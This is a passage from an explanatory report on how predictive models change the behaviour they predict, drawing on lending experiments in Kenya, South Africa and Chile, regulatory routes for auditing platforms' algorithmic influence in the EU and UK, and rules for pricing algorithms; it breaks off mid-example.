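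- **Control:** a fixed payment, whatever the person did with the phone.
- **Simple:** a payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and some amounts were deductions.
- **Complex:** up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person was, for example, a high earner. Some people saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviours, while others learned only the target and the reward.

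The control and simple weeks supplied the training data. The complex weeks tested the finished algorithms.

### What it costs to change a behaviour

Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ actions a week costs a person ½cΔ², where c differs between behaviours. Each further action then costs more than the last, and a person stops when the next one would cost as much as it earns. If the payment per action is β, this happens at Δ = β/c. The table applies this formula to some of the estimated costs.

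| Behaviour | Estimated c | Expected weekly change for 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column is a sensitivity estimated from real behaviour, whereas the researchers who simulated retraining on credit data set theirs by hand.

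These estimates are rough. In a simpler regression, an extra cent per text led people to send 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.1. The responses to all the incentives were jointly statistically significant (p < 0.001). People also responded less to deductions than to rewards, a difference the formula does not allow for.

Participants may have known more about manipulation than ordinary applicants do. To imitate what people would eventually discover for themselves, the team used focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant at the start, according to an earlier version of the paper (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*).

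### Building the costs into the model

Manipulation harms a lender's predictions because some people can change their behavior more easily than others. If every applicant sent ten fewer texts, the lender could correct its predictions by changing a constant. But Björkegren and colleagues estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as a person at the 10th. Two people with the same income and habits can therefore look different once a formula rewards certain behavior.

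Their "strategy-robust" method chooses the coefficients that give the smallest error after people have responded. With one feature x, it minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/cᵢ))²

where y is the correct payment, α is a constant and cᵢ is person i's cost. Ordinary regression leaves out the β/cᵢ.

As a made-up example, suppose y equals x when nobody responds, and x has a standard deviation of 1. Ease of manipulation, 1/cᵢ, also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to x. Once the constant has absorbed the average response, the expected squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the information lost by giving x less weight, and the second is the noise that manipulation adds.

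| Method | β | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the response | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until the model is stable | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Anticipate the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Retraining removes most of the error here, but it treats people's behaviour in each round as fixed. Accounting for how people will respond to the model yields the performatively optimal model, which puts less weight on x because doing so also reduces manipulation.

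Retraining did less well in the researchers' own simulations, which used the costs estimated in Kenya. It came close to the robust method after about four rounds and then got worse. For predictions of intelligence, the retrained model ended up less accurate than one that was never retrained.

### How the models performed

The comparison model used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and drops weak predictors. Both models could use at most three features, so participants could read the formula on a small screen. The income formulas paid a constant of about $3, plus these amounts in cents per action.

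| Feature | LASSO | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The robust formula cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters, because they are easy to change, and left the weight on calls nearly the same.

Björkegren and colleagues measured error as the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what a person received and what that person should have received given their true characteristic. Across all the characteristics they tested, the results were as follows.

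| Condition | Error with LASSO | Error with robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the LASSO formula raised its error by 23%. When people could see the formula in use, the robust model's error was 11% lower than LASSO's (p = 0.021). A firm that switched from a hidden LASSO formula to a visible robust one would have seen error rise by only 9%.

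For income alone, the robust model's advantage was $0.19, or 5%, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). That comparison had only 90 person-weeks under one model and 74 under the other. The pooled result is stronger, but its prediction tasks were not chosen at random. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they preferred characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different models. Some targets were also measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person had sent in the first week.

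Neither model was accurate. In the weeks when people saw the formula, the average payment was under $4, less than the typical error, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models degrade when people respond to them than about how well phone data identify good borrowers.

### How close this comes to a distribution map

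The Kenyan experiment partly fills the gap that Kehrenberg and colleagues noted in research on real distribution maps. It deployed a series of formulas, and its cost estimates can be used to predict the behaviour that any other linear formula using the same features would produce, so they are in effect an estimated distribution map.

That map had mixed accuracy in the complex weeks. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the visible robust model, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the visible LASSO model, far above the actual $4.64. It ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the robust model's advantage, at $3.76 instead of $0.51. A lender could use such a map to choose between models, but should not rely on it to estimate the damage from manipulation.

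The map also depends on what people know, which the theory leaves out. Among people who saw a formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% among people who did not see it. In the income challenge, for instance, people without the formula tended to send more texts even though high earners send fewer, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The same parameters can therefore produce different data depending on whether the firm publishes them.

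The study also leaves out other parts of a full map. The researchers could not estimate most cross-effects precisely, such as whether a reward for missed calls also changes the number of texts, so they set them all to zero. Each challenge lasted less than a week, so habits and advice from friends had little time to spread. The analysis covers only people who chose to take part and uploaded their data, so it cannot show whether a formula would change who applies.

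Most importantly, the true characteristics did not change. A person who makes more calls to look rich has the same income as before. In lending, however, the outcome is repayment, which a model's decisions can affect. The experiment's treatments were models and information about them. The results show that people will change their behaviour for a few dollars and that a firm can estimate the size of the change, but they provide no evidence on default.

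Running months of paid challenges is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to incentives. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations, a model built from the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement of one built from the measured costs for income, but none of it for intelligence.

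### Separating the price from the borrower in South Africa

Borrowers who pay higher interest rates often default more. High rates may attract people who were already likely to default, or they may make the same person less able or willing to repay, and only the second effect is outcome performativity.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two using 58,000 letters from a major South African lender to its former clients, each offering a loan at a random interest rate. After a borrower agreed to that rate, the lender revealed the contract rate, which was also random. Some borrowers therefore accepted a high rate and then paid a low one. The default rates in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

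| Rate offered | Rate charged | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 15% |
| High | Low | 13% |
| Low | Low | 12% |

The first two groups responded to the same offer, so the 2-point gap between them is the effect of the price. The last two paid the same rate, so the 1-point gap between them reflects who accepted the offer. A lender's ordinary records contain only the first and third groups, which differ by 3 points.

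The experiment also randomly promised some borrowers good terms on future loans if they repaid. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard, meaning that the terms of a loan changed how borrowers behaved after taking it. By their rough estimate, moral hazard accounted for 13 to 21% of defaults. The evidence was clearest for the promise about future loans and weaker for the contract rate itself.

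Here the lender varied a price and an incentive but not its prediction model. The results make it plausible that an AI lender could raise or lower default through the terms it sets. To estimate the size of that effect, an investigator would also need to know how much the model changes those terms. For example, if a model raised some borrowers' interest rates by 4 percentage points, and each point added half a percentage point to their default rate, the model would raise that default rate by 2 percentage points.

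### Deleting default records in Chile

In 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used machine learning to estimate how the deletion changed the risk that lenders would predict for each borrower. They then compared borrowing before and after the deletion.

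Lenders could no longer distinguish many people who had defaulted from similar people who had not, so predicted risk fell for those who had defaulted and rose for those who had not. Borrowing increased by 11.8% among people whose predicted risk fell and dropped by 6.4% among those whose predicted risk rose. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

The people who lost access to credit had no defaults on record. Predictions about them changed because the law removed other people's records, and a trial on a few hundred borrowers would have missed this form of interference.

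The treatment changed the information available to lenders. This is closer to a change of model than the South African experiment was, because deleting a record removes an input from every lender's model at once. The results suggest that adding or removing an input can redistribute credit nationally. But the researchers reconstructed the predictions themselves and studied how much people borrowed. Their estimates do not show how much a single AI lender could change borrowing, or whether its decisions would change repayment.

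### Showing borrowers their scores

Just learning their score can also affect people. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 US student-loan borrowers. The treatment group received messages telling them they could view their FICO score, the most widely used US credit score.

These messages reduced late payments and raised the average credit score, though by less than one point on a scale from 300 to 850. That average covers everyone who received the messages, including many who never looked at their score. In a survey, people in the treatment group were less likely to overestimate their score, which suggests some had been too optimistic about their credit.

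The treatment gave borrowers information and left the scoring model unchanged. As in Kenya, people's data changed because of what they knew about the model. But paying on time actually improves repayment, whereas sending fewer texts only makes a person look richer. Applicants could respond in either way if an AI lender told them their scores.

### Repayments that nobody observes

The Kenyan researchers knew the true characteristics of the people they paid, so they could calculate the error for each person. A lender cannot do this for every applicant because it sees repayment only on the loans it grants, a problem known as selective labels.

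Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. Half are salaried, and 5% of them would default. The other half are self-employed, and 10% of them would default. Each repaid loan earns the lender $10 and each default costs it $70, so lending is profitable below a default rate of 12.5%. A new model wrongly predicts a 15% default rate for the self-employed applicants, so the lender refuses them all.

| Result | Old model approves everyone | New model refuses the self-employed |
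|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,000 | 500 |
| Recorded default rate | 7.5% | 5% |
| Profit | $4,000 | $3,000 |

The recorded default rate falls even though the lender earns less and every applicant is as risky as before. The mistake can also last indefinitely, because the new model produces no repayment records for self-employed people, so retraining on its own data cannot reveal that their true default rate is 10%.

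*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that this problem can leave a retrained model as far from the best model as the allowed range permits. In its example, everyone would repay, but the model accepts only a tenth of applicants. Retraining on those applicants moves the model to one end of the allowed range, while the best model for the whole population is at the other end. Nobody in the example responds to the model, so the entire gap comes from the missing records of rejected applicants.

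The paper's method assumes the worst within limits. In the loan example, the new model's records contain 25 defaults and no information about the 500 refused applicants. The default rate for all 1,000 could be from 2.5%, if none of the refused applicants would default, to 52.5%, if all of them would. If the lender can assume that the rates for accepted and refused applicants differ by at most 15 percentage points, the upper limit falls to 12.5%. The method applies this reasoning to each refused applicant, based on how similar people accepted by any earlier model repaid, and then trains the next model against the worst case.

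The researchers tested the method in a lending simulation based on US credit-score data. Complete repayment records would have produced a particular stable model, and after 400 rounds of retraining, the method came closer to that model than the alternatives they tried. Training only on accepted applicants did worse, and adding data from earlier deployments hardly helped. The main tests assumed that the lender knew how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. The researchers acknowledge that a lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone.

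Randomly assigning applicants to the two models would not solve the problem by itself. In the loan example, the default rates would be 7.5% and 5%, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the new model had made people more reliable. One solution is to compare only the applicants whom both models would approve based on data collected before the assignment. These are the salaried applicants, who default at 5% under either model, so the estimated effect on behaviour is correctly zero.

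That comparison provides no information about the self-employed, because the lender approves none of them under the new model. To learn their default rate, the lender has to approve some of them at random. If it approved 100 and 10 defaulted, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 16%, which includes both the true rate and the model's mistaken 15%. With 1,000 random approvals and 100 defaults, the interval would be about 8% to 12%, enough to show that lending to them is profitable. But a lender that trusted its model would expect to lose $2 on each of those loans, or $2,000 in all.

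## Whether an outside auditor can obtain the measurement

A lender can approve loans at random, and a platform can control which data its algorithm learns from. An outside auditor can do neither without the firm's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. The table compares four ways the auditor could get a measurement.

| Route | What it can estimate | Main cost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
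| Volunteers' browsers | Effects of rearranging or hiding what a page shows | Recruiting and paying participants | The platform, by redesigning its pages |
| Data requested from the firm | Effects of changes the firm has already tested or made | Months of legal and data-protection work | The regulator that vets the request, and the firm for a time |
| Experiments under order | Effects of changes the regulator chooses | Staff time at the regulator and the firm | The regulator, by not using its power, and the firm for a time, by going to court |
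| Auditors inside the firm | Anything from compliance with rules to causal effects, depending on their instructions | Fees, usually paid by the firm | Whoever sets the instructions |

### Volunteers' browsers

Powermeter and the later browser-extension studies needed no permission from a platform or a regulator. But an extension can only alter what reaches the browser. It does not work inside a phone app, and it cannot change a rent recommendation or a credit decision.

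Small effects also make this route expensive. A simple test needs about 43,000 people to detect an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found on polarisation, and paying each of them $20 would cost $860,000. Platforms covered by the EU's rules for very large platforms have at least 45 million users in the EU, so any of them could run a test of that size on less than 0.1% of its users.

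Platforms have also closed tools that gave outside researchers data for observational studies. X withdrew its free data feed for academics in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A browser extension is vulnerable in a different way, because a redesign can stop it from recognising the items on a page.

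### Data requested from the firm

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data from very large platforms and search engines, provided they use it to study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. Regulators can also require these firms to explain how their algorithms work and how they test them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what researchers can request. Several of them match the methods in earlier sections:

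- Results of A/B tests give the average effect of changes the firm has tried.
- Records of what each person saw and did could support the method of Cheng and colleagues, which uses natural variation over time.
- Logs of changes to moderation systems give the dates needed for a before-and-after study.
- Prices and quantities sold on a marketplace could show how a pricing or ranking change affected trade.

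The A/B tests are the most valuable of these because the firm has already randomised its users. But an auditor who searches them for the largest effect can overestimate it. Suppose a platform ran 100 tests of changes that had no effect on viewing, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.5 minutes a day. The largest estimate, ignoring its sign, would typically be about 1.4 minutes by chance alone. An auditor with individual users' records can avoid this error by using half the users to pick the change with the largest effect and the other half to estimate its effect.

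Article 40 does not let researchers order a new test. Under the delegated regulation, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request for data that do not exist, such as results for a chronological feed it never tested. The platform cannot automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, although the regulator may impose stricter security conditions.

The procedure can be slow even when everyone meets the deadlines.

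| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| The firm asks for changes to the request | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on those changes | 15 days |
| The firm asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation starts, if the regulator agrees to it | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

Together these steps take about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months.

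*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a failed attempt to get TikTok data for a study of paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which decides because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of seven criteria. The team had not even proved that its members were university researchers, because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that applicants need their university's lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff from the start.

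Demand for data access is high. In a survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators met the platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests. But no application for non-public data had been approved by mid-September, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, whose conference talk Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller also said that the catalogues in which platforms must list their data are highly superficial, so applicants often have to guess what exists.

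Article 40 also covers only some of the systems that researchers have evidence on. The EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, as Bruns notes, but the law does not cover a lender, a fuel retailer or a supplier of rental software unless that company also runs a designated platform.

### Experiments under order

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a power that Article 40 does not grant. Under section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, it can require a firm to change its usual conduct towards some or all of its users, or to perform a specified test, to generate information. The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* gives field trials of algorithms as an example. An investigator with this power could choose the action set instead of relying on changes the firm happened to try.

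The CMA can use the power only for its work on digital markets. That work centres on firms it has designated as having strategic market status, meaning substantial and entrenched market power. Under its guidance, the CMA considers whether the test would provide important evidence, whether the firm could carry it out reliably, and whether the cost is proportionate. Large platforms that already run A/B tests should find it hard to argue that a test is not feasible. Amazon called the powers unprecedented in its response to a draft of the guidance.

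Under the guidance, field trials are a possibility, but the CMA has so far taken a lighter approach to Google's ranking. In June 2026, it required Google to rank search results fairly. It had proposed that Google examine whether a ranking policy was harming a UK market when complaints suggested this, but dropped the proposal after agreeing with Google that such analysis was the regulator's job. Google must instead notify the CMA if at least 50 publishers give feedback on a major change within 30 business days of its full rollout.

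A count of complaints is a poor substitute for a measurement. If a change made 10,000 small websites each lose 5% of their visitors, most of the owners might not notice or might blame the season. Fifty well-organised publishers could reach the threshold over a change with no average effect. The CMA can still order a test if it becomes concerned, and it could use a complaint to decide where to look.

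The reporting rules come closer to providing a measurement. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) requires Google to state the highest share of UK search traffic it used to test each major change before launch. Google must also describe its tests of new search features and supply relevant internal documents. The first report is due on 17 January 2027. The notice does not specifically require Google to report the estimated effect on clicks to outside websites. Adding that figure would probably take little extra work where Google has already run the test, and it would give the CMA a lower bound on Google's performative power.

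Firms can delay even a demand for existing data. In February 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, asked Meta, TikTok and X for information that included how many users had seen harmful content. X called this the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, 2026). The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost on 30 October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). The court found that they had not shown the demands to be disproportionately burdensome (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Even complete answers would measure exposure only under the current algorithms. To find out how much of that exposure the algorithms cause, Ofcom would also need figures for users who had a different version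 of the algorithms.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written reports, answers to questions and testimony. The FTC could use these to obtain the results of past A/B tests. Unlike British law, the US statute does not expressly provide a power to make a firm run a new test on its users.

### Auditors inside the firm

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor is entitled to relevant data and access to the premises, so it could see far more than a researcher who collects data through a browser extension. But the auditor judges whether the firm has met its legal obligations, which it can often do without estimating any effect on users.

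Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the 2026 audits and the risk assessments published with them do not address whether firms are keeping users safe. For example, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, and its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. That finding identifies a missing safeguard but does not estimate how many children age checks would keep away. TikTok's risk assessment counts 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform, and the count does not show whether the labels changed what anyone believed or watched.

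British law allows a more targeted audit. Under section 79 of the 2024 Act, the CMA can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a subject it chooses, make the firm pay, and require the firm to provide access to its staff, equipment and data. The CMA could also order an experiment under section 69 and appoint a statistician as the skilled person to check it. This combination could provide stronger evidence than the other three routes, because the statistician could verify the random assignment, see the raw results and observe how the algorithm retrains.

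For Google's ranking, the CMA had proposed starting with an independent audit of the company's processes. Google called this unnecessary and inefficient, and the CMA settled for a written plan from Google on how it would comply. The CMA can still commission a skilled person's report later.

### Firms that prepare for the audit

A firm that knows what an auditor will measure can change its system beforehand. The CMA expects to send firms a draft of any order for a test, which helps prevent impractical designs but also gives firms advance notice. Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election study show that a baseline can also shift during a study, although nobody has accused Meta of making the changes because of the study.

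A third group of users can reveal such a shift. In this made-up example, the auditor measures average daily viewing on a video platform.

| Version of the system | Minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Running before the firm heard of the audit | 40 |
| Running during the audit | 37 |
| Alternative chosen by the auditor | 34 |

An auditor with only the last two groups would report an effect of 3 minutes, but the effect measured against the earlier version is 6 minutes. The earlier version should keep its old code and settings but keep retraining on new data. Otherwise, users might watch less just because its recommendations were out of date.

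The firm would have to run the old version honestly. To check this, the CMA can ask for records of how the code has changed. Under section 71, it can also observe a test, but only if the firm has already failed to comply with an order or to assist a skilled person. The CMA can avoid waiting for such a failure by appointing a skilled person at the outset.

### Consent

Volunteers in a browser study agree to take part. Most users in an experiment ordered by a regulator would not know about it, and section 69 does not mention their consent. An ordered test of a minor change may add little risk, since platforms already run A/B tests on their users. But a regulator has a stronger duty than a platform to justify what it does to people, because it acts with the authority of the state and users can leave a platform whose tests they dislike.

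The CMA also uses trials in its separate market investigations to test how firms present information to customers before it sets the rules (CMA, 2026). In response to the draft guidance, CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, argued that no trial should go ahead without full consideration of its risks, including those to privacy, security and trust. Firms have an interest in making trials harder, but the risks are real. The Bing experiment in the Google Shopping case, for example, made search results worse.

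If an auditor asks everyone for permission, the sample will include only willing people, who may respond differently from the rest. A compromise is to ask for consent before running surveys or using sensitive data, and to test only low-risk changes without consent. An auditor can also choose changes likely to help people, such as showing them fewer hostile posts. For a lender, this would mean approving some extra applicants at random and never refusing anyone who would otherwise get a loan.

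This caution limits what the auditor can learn. A test that switches an algorithm off can miss the effect of switching it on, as the X experiment showed. Excluding harmful changes from the action set can also make the measured power far lower than the firm's full power.

### Slow effects

Some responses, such as the gradual move from traditional search engines to ChatGPT, take longer than a typical trial. A platform can track such changes by keeping a small random group on the alternative version for a year or more. An outside team would struggle to do this because volunteers uninstall extensions and change devices.

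Even a long trial on a few users leaves out the responses of creators, advertisers and websites. Changing the system for entire regions can capture some of these responses, but a website owner who earns money from readers in every region may not respond to a change in one.

### A minimum protocol

An auditor should fix the terms of the measurement before seeing any results. The example in this table is a hypothetical video platform with 20 million adult users in the UK.

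| Item | What the auditor should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose behaviour the test measures | All adult viewers in the UK, but not creators |
| Action set | Every change the test will try | Turning autoplay off; recommending only channels the viewer follows |
| Outcome | The measure, its unit and any subgroups | Minutes watched per day, overall and for viewers under and over 30 |
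| Baseline | The version and date, and how it retrains | The version running a month before the draft order, retrained weekly, plus the current version |
| Duration | Length and how often to report | 26 weeks, with results for each week |
| Sample size | The smallest effect the test should detect | 56,500 people in each of four groups, enough for an 80% chance of detecting 1 minute |
| Disclosure | What the public will see and when | The plan before the test; afterwards all results, including null ones, and a log of changes to the system |

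The sample size is based on an assumed standard deviation of 60 minutes in daily viewing. The four groups contain 226,000 people, or about 1.1% of the platform's adult users. The firm may have good reasons to keep code and personal data confidential, but it does not need to hide the average effects.

Suppose turning autoplay off reduces viewing by 4 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 4.7). The auditor can report that the platform's power over these viewers is at least 3.3 minutes a day, allowing for sampling error and assuming no interference. If neither of the two changes tested has a detectable effect, the auditor should publish the confidence intervals and say that they apply only to those changes.

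## Whether the measure could decide which deployments need oversight

Suppose an auditor reports that a video platform's power over its viewers is at least 3.3 minutes a day. No EU or UK law attaches a consequence to that number. EU and UK laws base extra oversight of firms and systems on things that are easier to count or list, such as users, revenue and types of use.

### What triggers oversight now

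| Law | Main trigger | What the trigger stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | A platform or search engine has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Reach |
| EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | A firm has EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years or a market value of €75 billion, and its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Control over businesses' access to customers |
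| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | A firm has entrenched market power and strategic significance in a digital activity, and turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide | Market power |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system has a listed use, such as credit scoring, or is part of certain regulated products | The harm an error could do |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | Capability |

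The DSA threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. Firms publish their own user numbers and must update them at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA*. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox all declared numbers above the threshold. They have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's figure of 159.1 million counts only people who use its search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. So even a simple count of users depends on what the firm and the regulator treat as the service.

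The DMA also lets the European Commission investigate and designate firms that fall below its numerical thresholds. Cloud providers' individual users are hard to count because the providers mostly sell to companies, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). The Commission therefore investigated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services for more than a year before designating both on 8 December 2026. It found that they were the two largest providers in the EU and that their technical features made switching difficult, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The investigation took about six times as long as the 45 working days the Commission has to designate a firm that meets the thresholds.

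In the UK, Google's mobile platform has strategic market status until October 2030, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years*. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would extend the status to Microsoft's business software, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027. The 2024 Act gives four ways to show strategic significance. One is that the firm's position would let it determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave, which is close to performative power. But the Act does not specify how to measure that influence, and the CMA can rely on one of the other three instead.

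The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are 16 and 12 months later than planned, partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mainly bought time.

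One of the delayed duties, in Article 15, concerns feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' future inputs. This duty applies only once a system counts as high-risk, so the strength of a feedback loop does not bring a system under the Act. The duty also excludes models that do not learn after release. A lender could use the same credit model for ten years and charge some borrowers rates that push them into default without creating the kind of loop that Article 15 describes.

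Some influential systems would fall outside every row of the table. RealPage's software recommended rents for millions of US apartments. A similar supplier in Europe would have far fewer than 45 million users, since its users would be property managers, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include setting rents.

### What a measurement would add

Competition authorities usually start by defining a market. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, squares each firm's percentage share of that market and adds the results. A platform with 60% of short-video viewing but only 15% of all online video viewing would contribute 3,600 points to the index in the first market and 225 in the second, so the result depends heavily on which market the authority chooses. If turning off autoplay reduces viewing on the platform by 4 minutes a day, that figure does not depend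 on how the market is defined.

Hardt and colleagues point to other weaknesses in the usual measures. Market shares based on the number of accounts count inactive users the same as active ones. The Lerner index, which measures how far a firm can raise its price above marginal cost, needs a competitive benchmark that is hard to find for digital platforms. If a regulator overlooks a competitor, the market share it calculates will be too high, but a causal measurement will still reflect that competitor because its presence affects how people respond.

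If a regulator used measured influence to decide which deployments need oversight, a firm could challenge the regulator's choice of population, outcome and action set in court. The regulator would also need a separate threshold for each kind of outcome, because nobody can say whether an effect of 0.12 clicks per search is larger than an effect of $25 a month in rent without deciding how much a click matters.

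Hardt and colleagues propose performative power as a way to flag situations for further investigation. They leave open how best to define it for a particular market.

### Sorting by strength and impact

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) offers a grid for deciding how to manage a predictive model. Its axes are strength, which is how much deployment changes the data the model is later trained or judged on, and impact, which is how serious the consequences of that change are. The paper gives an example for each combination of the two.

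| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low strength** | Earthquake aftershock forecast | Retail stock forecast | Model that exploits a market weakness once |
| **Medium strength** | Music recommendation | Online shop recommendation | Bail risk score |
| **High strength** | Behaviour of game characters | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit score |

Impact here includes only consequences that come from the model's influence on what it predicts. A hurricane forecast can save thousands of lives, but its performative impact is negligible because it does not change the hurricane.

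The paper recommends ordinary monitoring for the first two examples in the top row. For strong or medium influence with low impact, it recommends automated methods such as retraining. It recommends human governance for everything in the last column, whatever the strength of influence. The written definitions of these three zones do not cover online shop recommendations or surge pricing, although the paper suggests automated methods for both. Those two examples resemble many of the systems regulators argue about, including search rankings and pricing software.

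If a regulator adopted the grid, measuring strength would not change decisions about high-impact systems, because they would all receive governance anyway. It would matter most for systems in the middle column. The regulator would still need evidence that a system influences people at all before it could assess the impact of that influence.

Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a system in a cell is subjective. Some of their placements are debatable. They rate the impact of retail stock forecasts as medium because inaccurate forecasts waste money, but by their definition such losses should not count unless the forecasts change demand. They put credit scores in the highest category because a score can cause the default it predicts. The South African lending experiment makes this plausible but does not show that the effect of a typical score is large. An experiment on the score itself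 could measure that effect instead of leaving it to judgement.

### Rules for pricing algorithms

Regulators have already had to decide how much evidence of an effect they need before restricting pricing software. Under US antitrust law, courts treat some practices as illegal whatever their effects (the per se rule) and judge others by their purpose, effects and market context (the rule of reason). *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) classifies existing and proposed rules in these terms.

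| Rule | What the regulator checks | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Whether a firm uses the software | Per se |
| Formal proof | Whether the seller can prove that its code meets a specification | Per se |
| Code review | Whether the code looks competitive in its market | Rule of reason |
| Standard tests | How the algorithm responds to a fixed set of inputs | Per se |
| Pricing wrapper | Whether the seller has attached a program that constrains its algorithm | Per se |
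| Data audit | Whether the seller's prices and sales pass a statistical test | Per se |

San Francisco's 2024 ordinance bans rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data, though Hartline and colleagues describe it as covering all algorithmic rent-setting. A ban is easy to enforce because nobody has to measure anything, but it can also stop useful software. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with rental software charged less than others during the 2008 to 2010 recession, and a broad ban would have prevented those lower rents.

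The data audit, which Hartline and colleagues favour, addresses a gap in the law. In the United States, collusion without communication is generally legal, yet pricing programs in simulations have learned to keep prices high without communicating. The audit checks a seller's own data for a sign of this by measuring calibrated regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by replacing every instance of each price it chose with one better price.

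Suppose a seller charges $10 on half of all days and $12 on the other half. The table shows the daily profit at each possible price.

| Price the seller chose | Profit at $10 | Profit at $11 | Profit at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | $80 | $70 |
| $12 | $85 | $100 | $90 |

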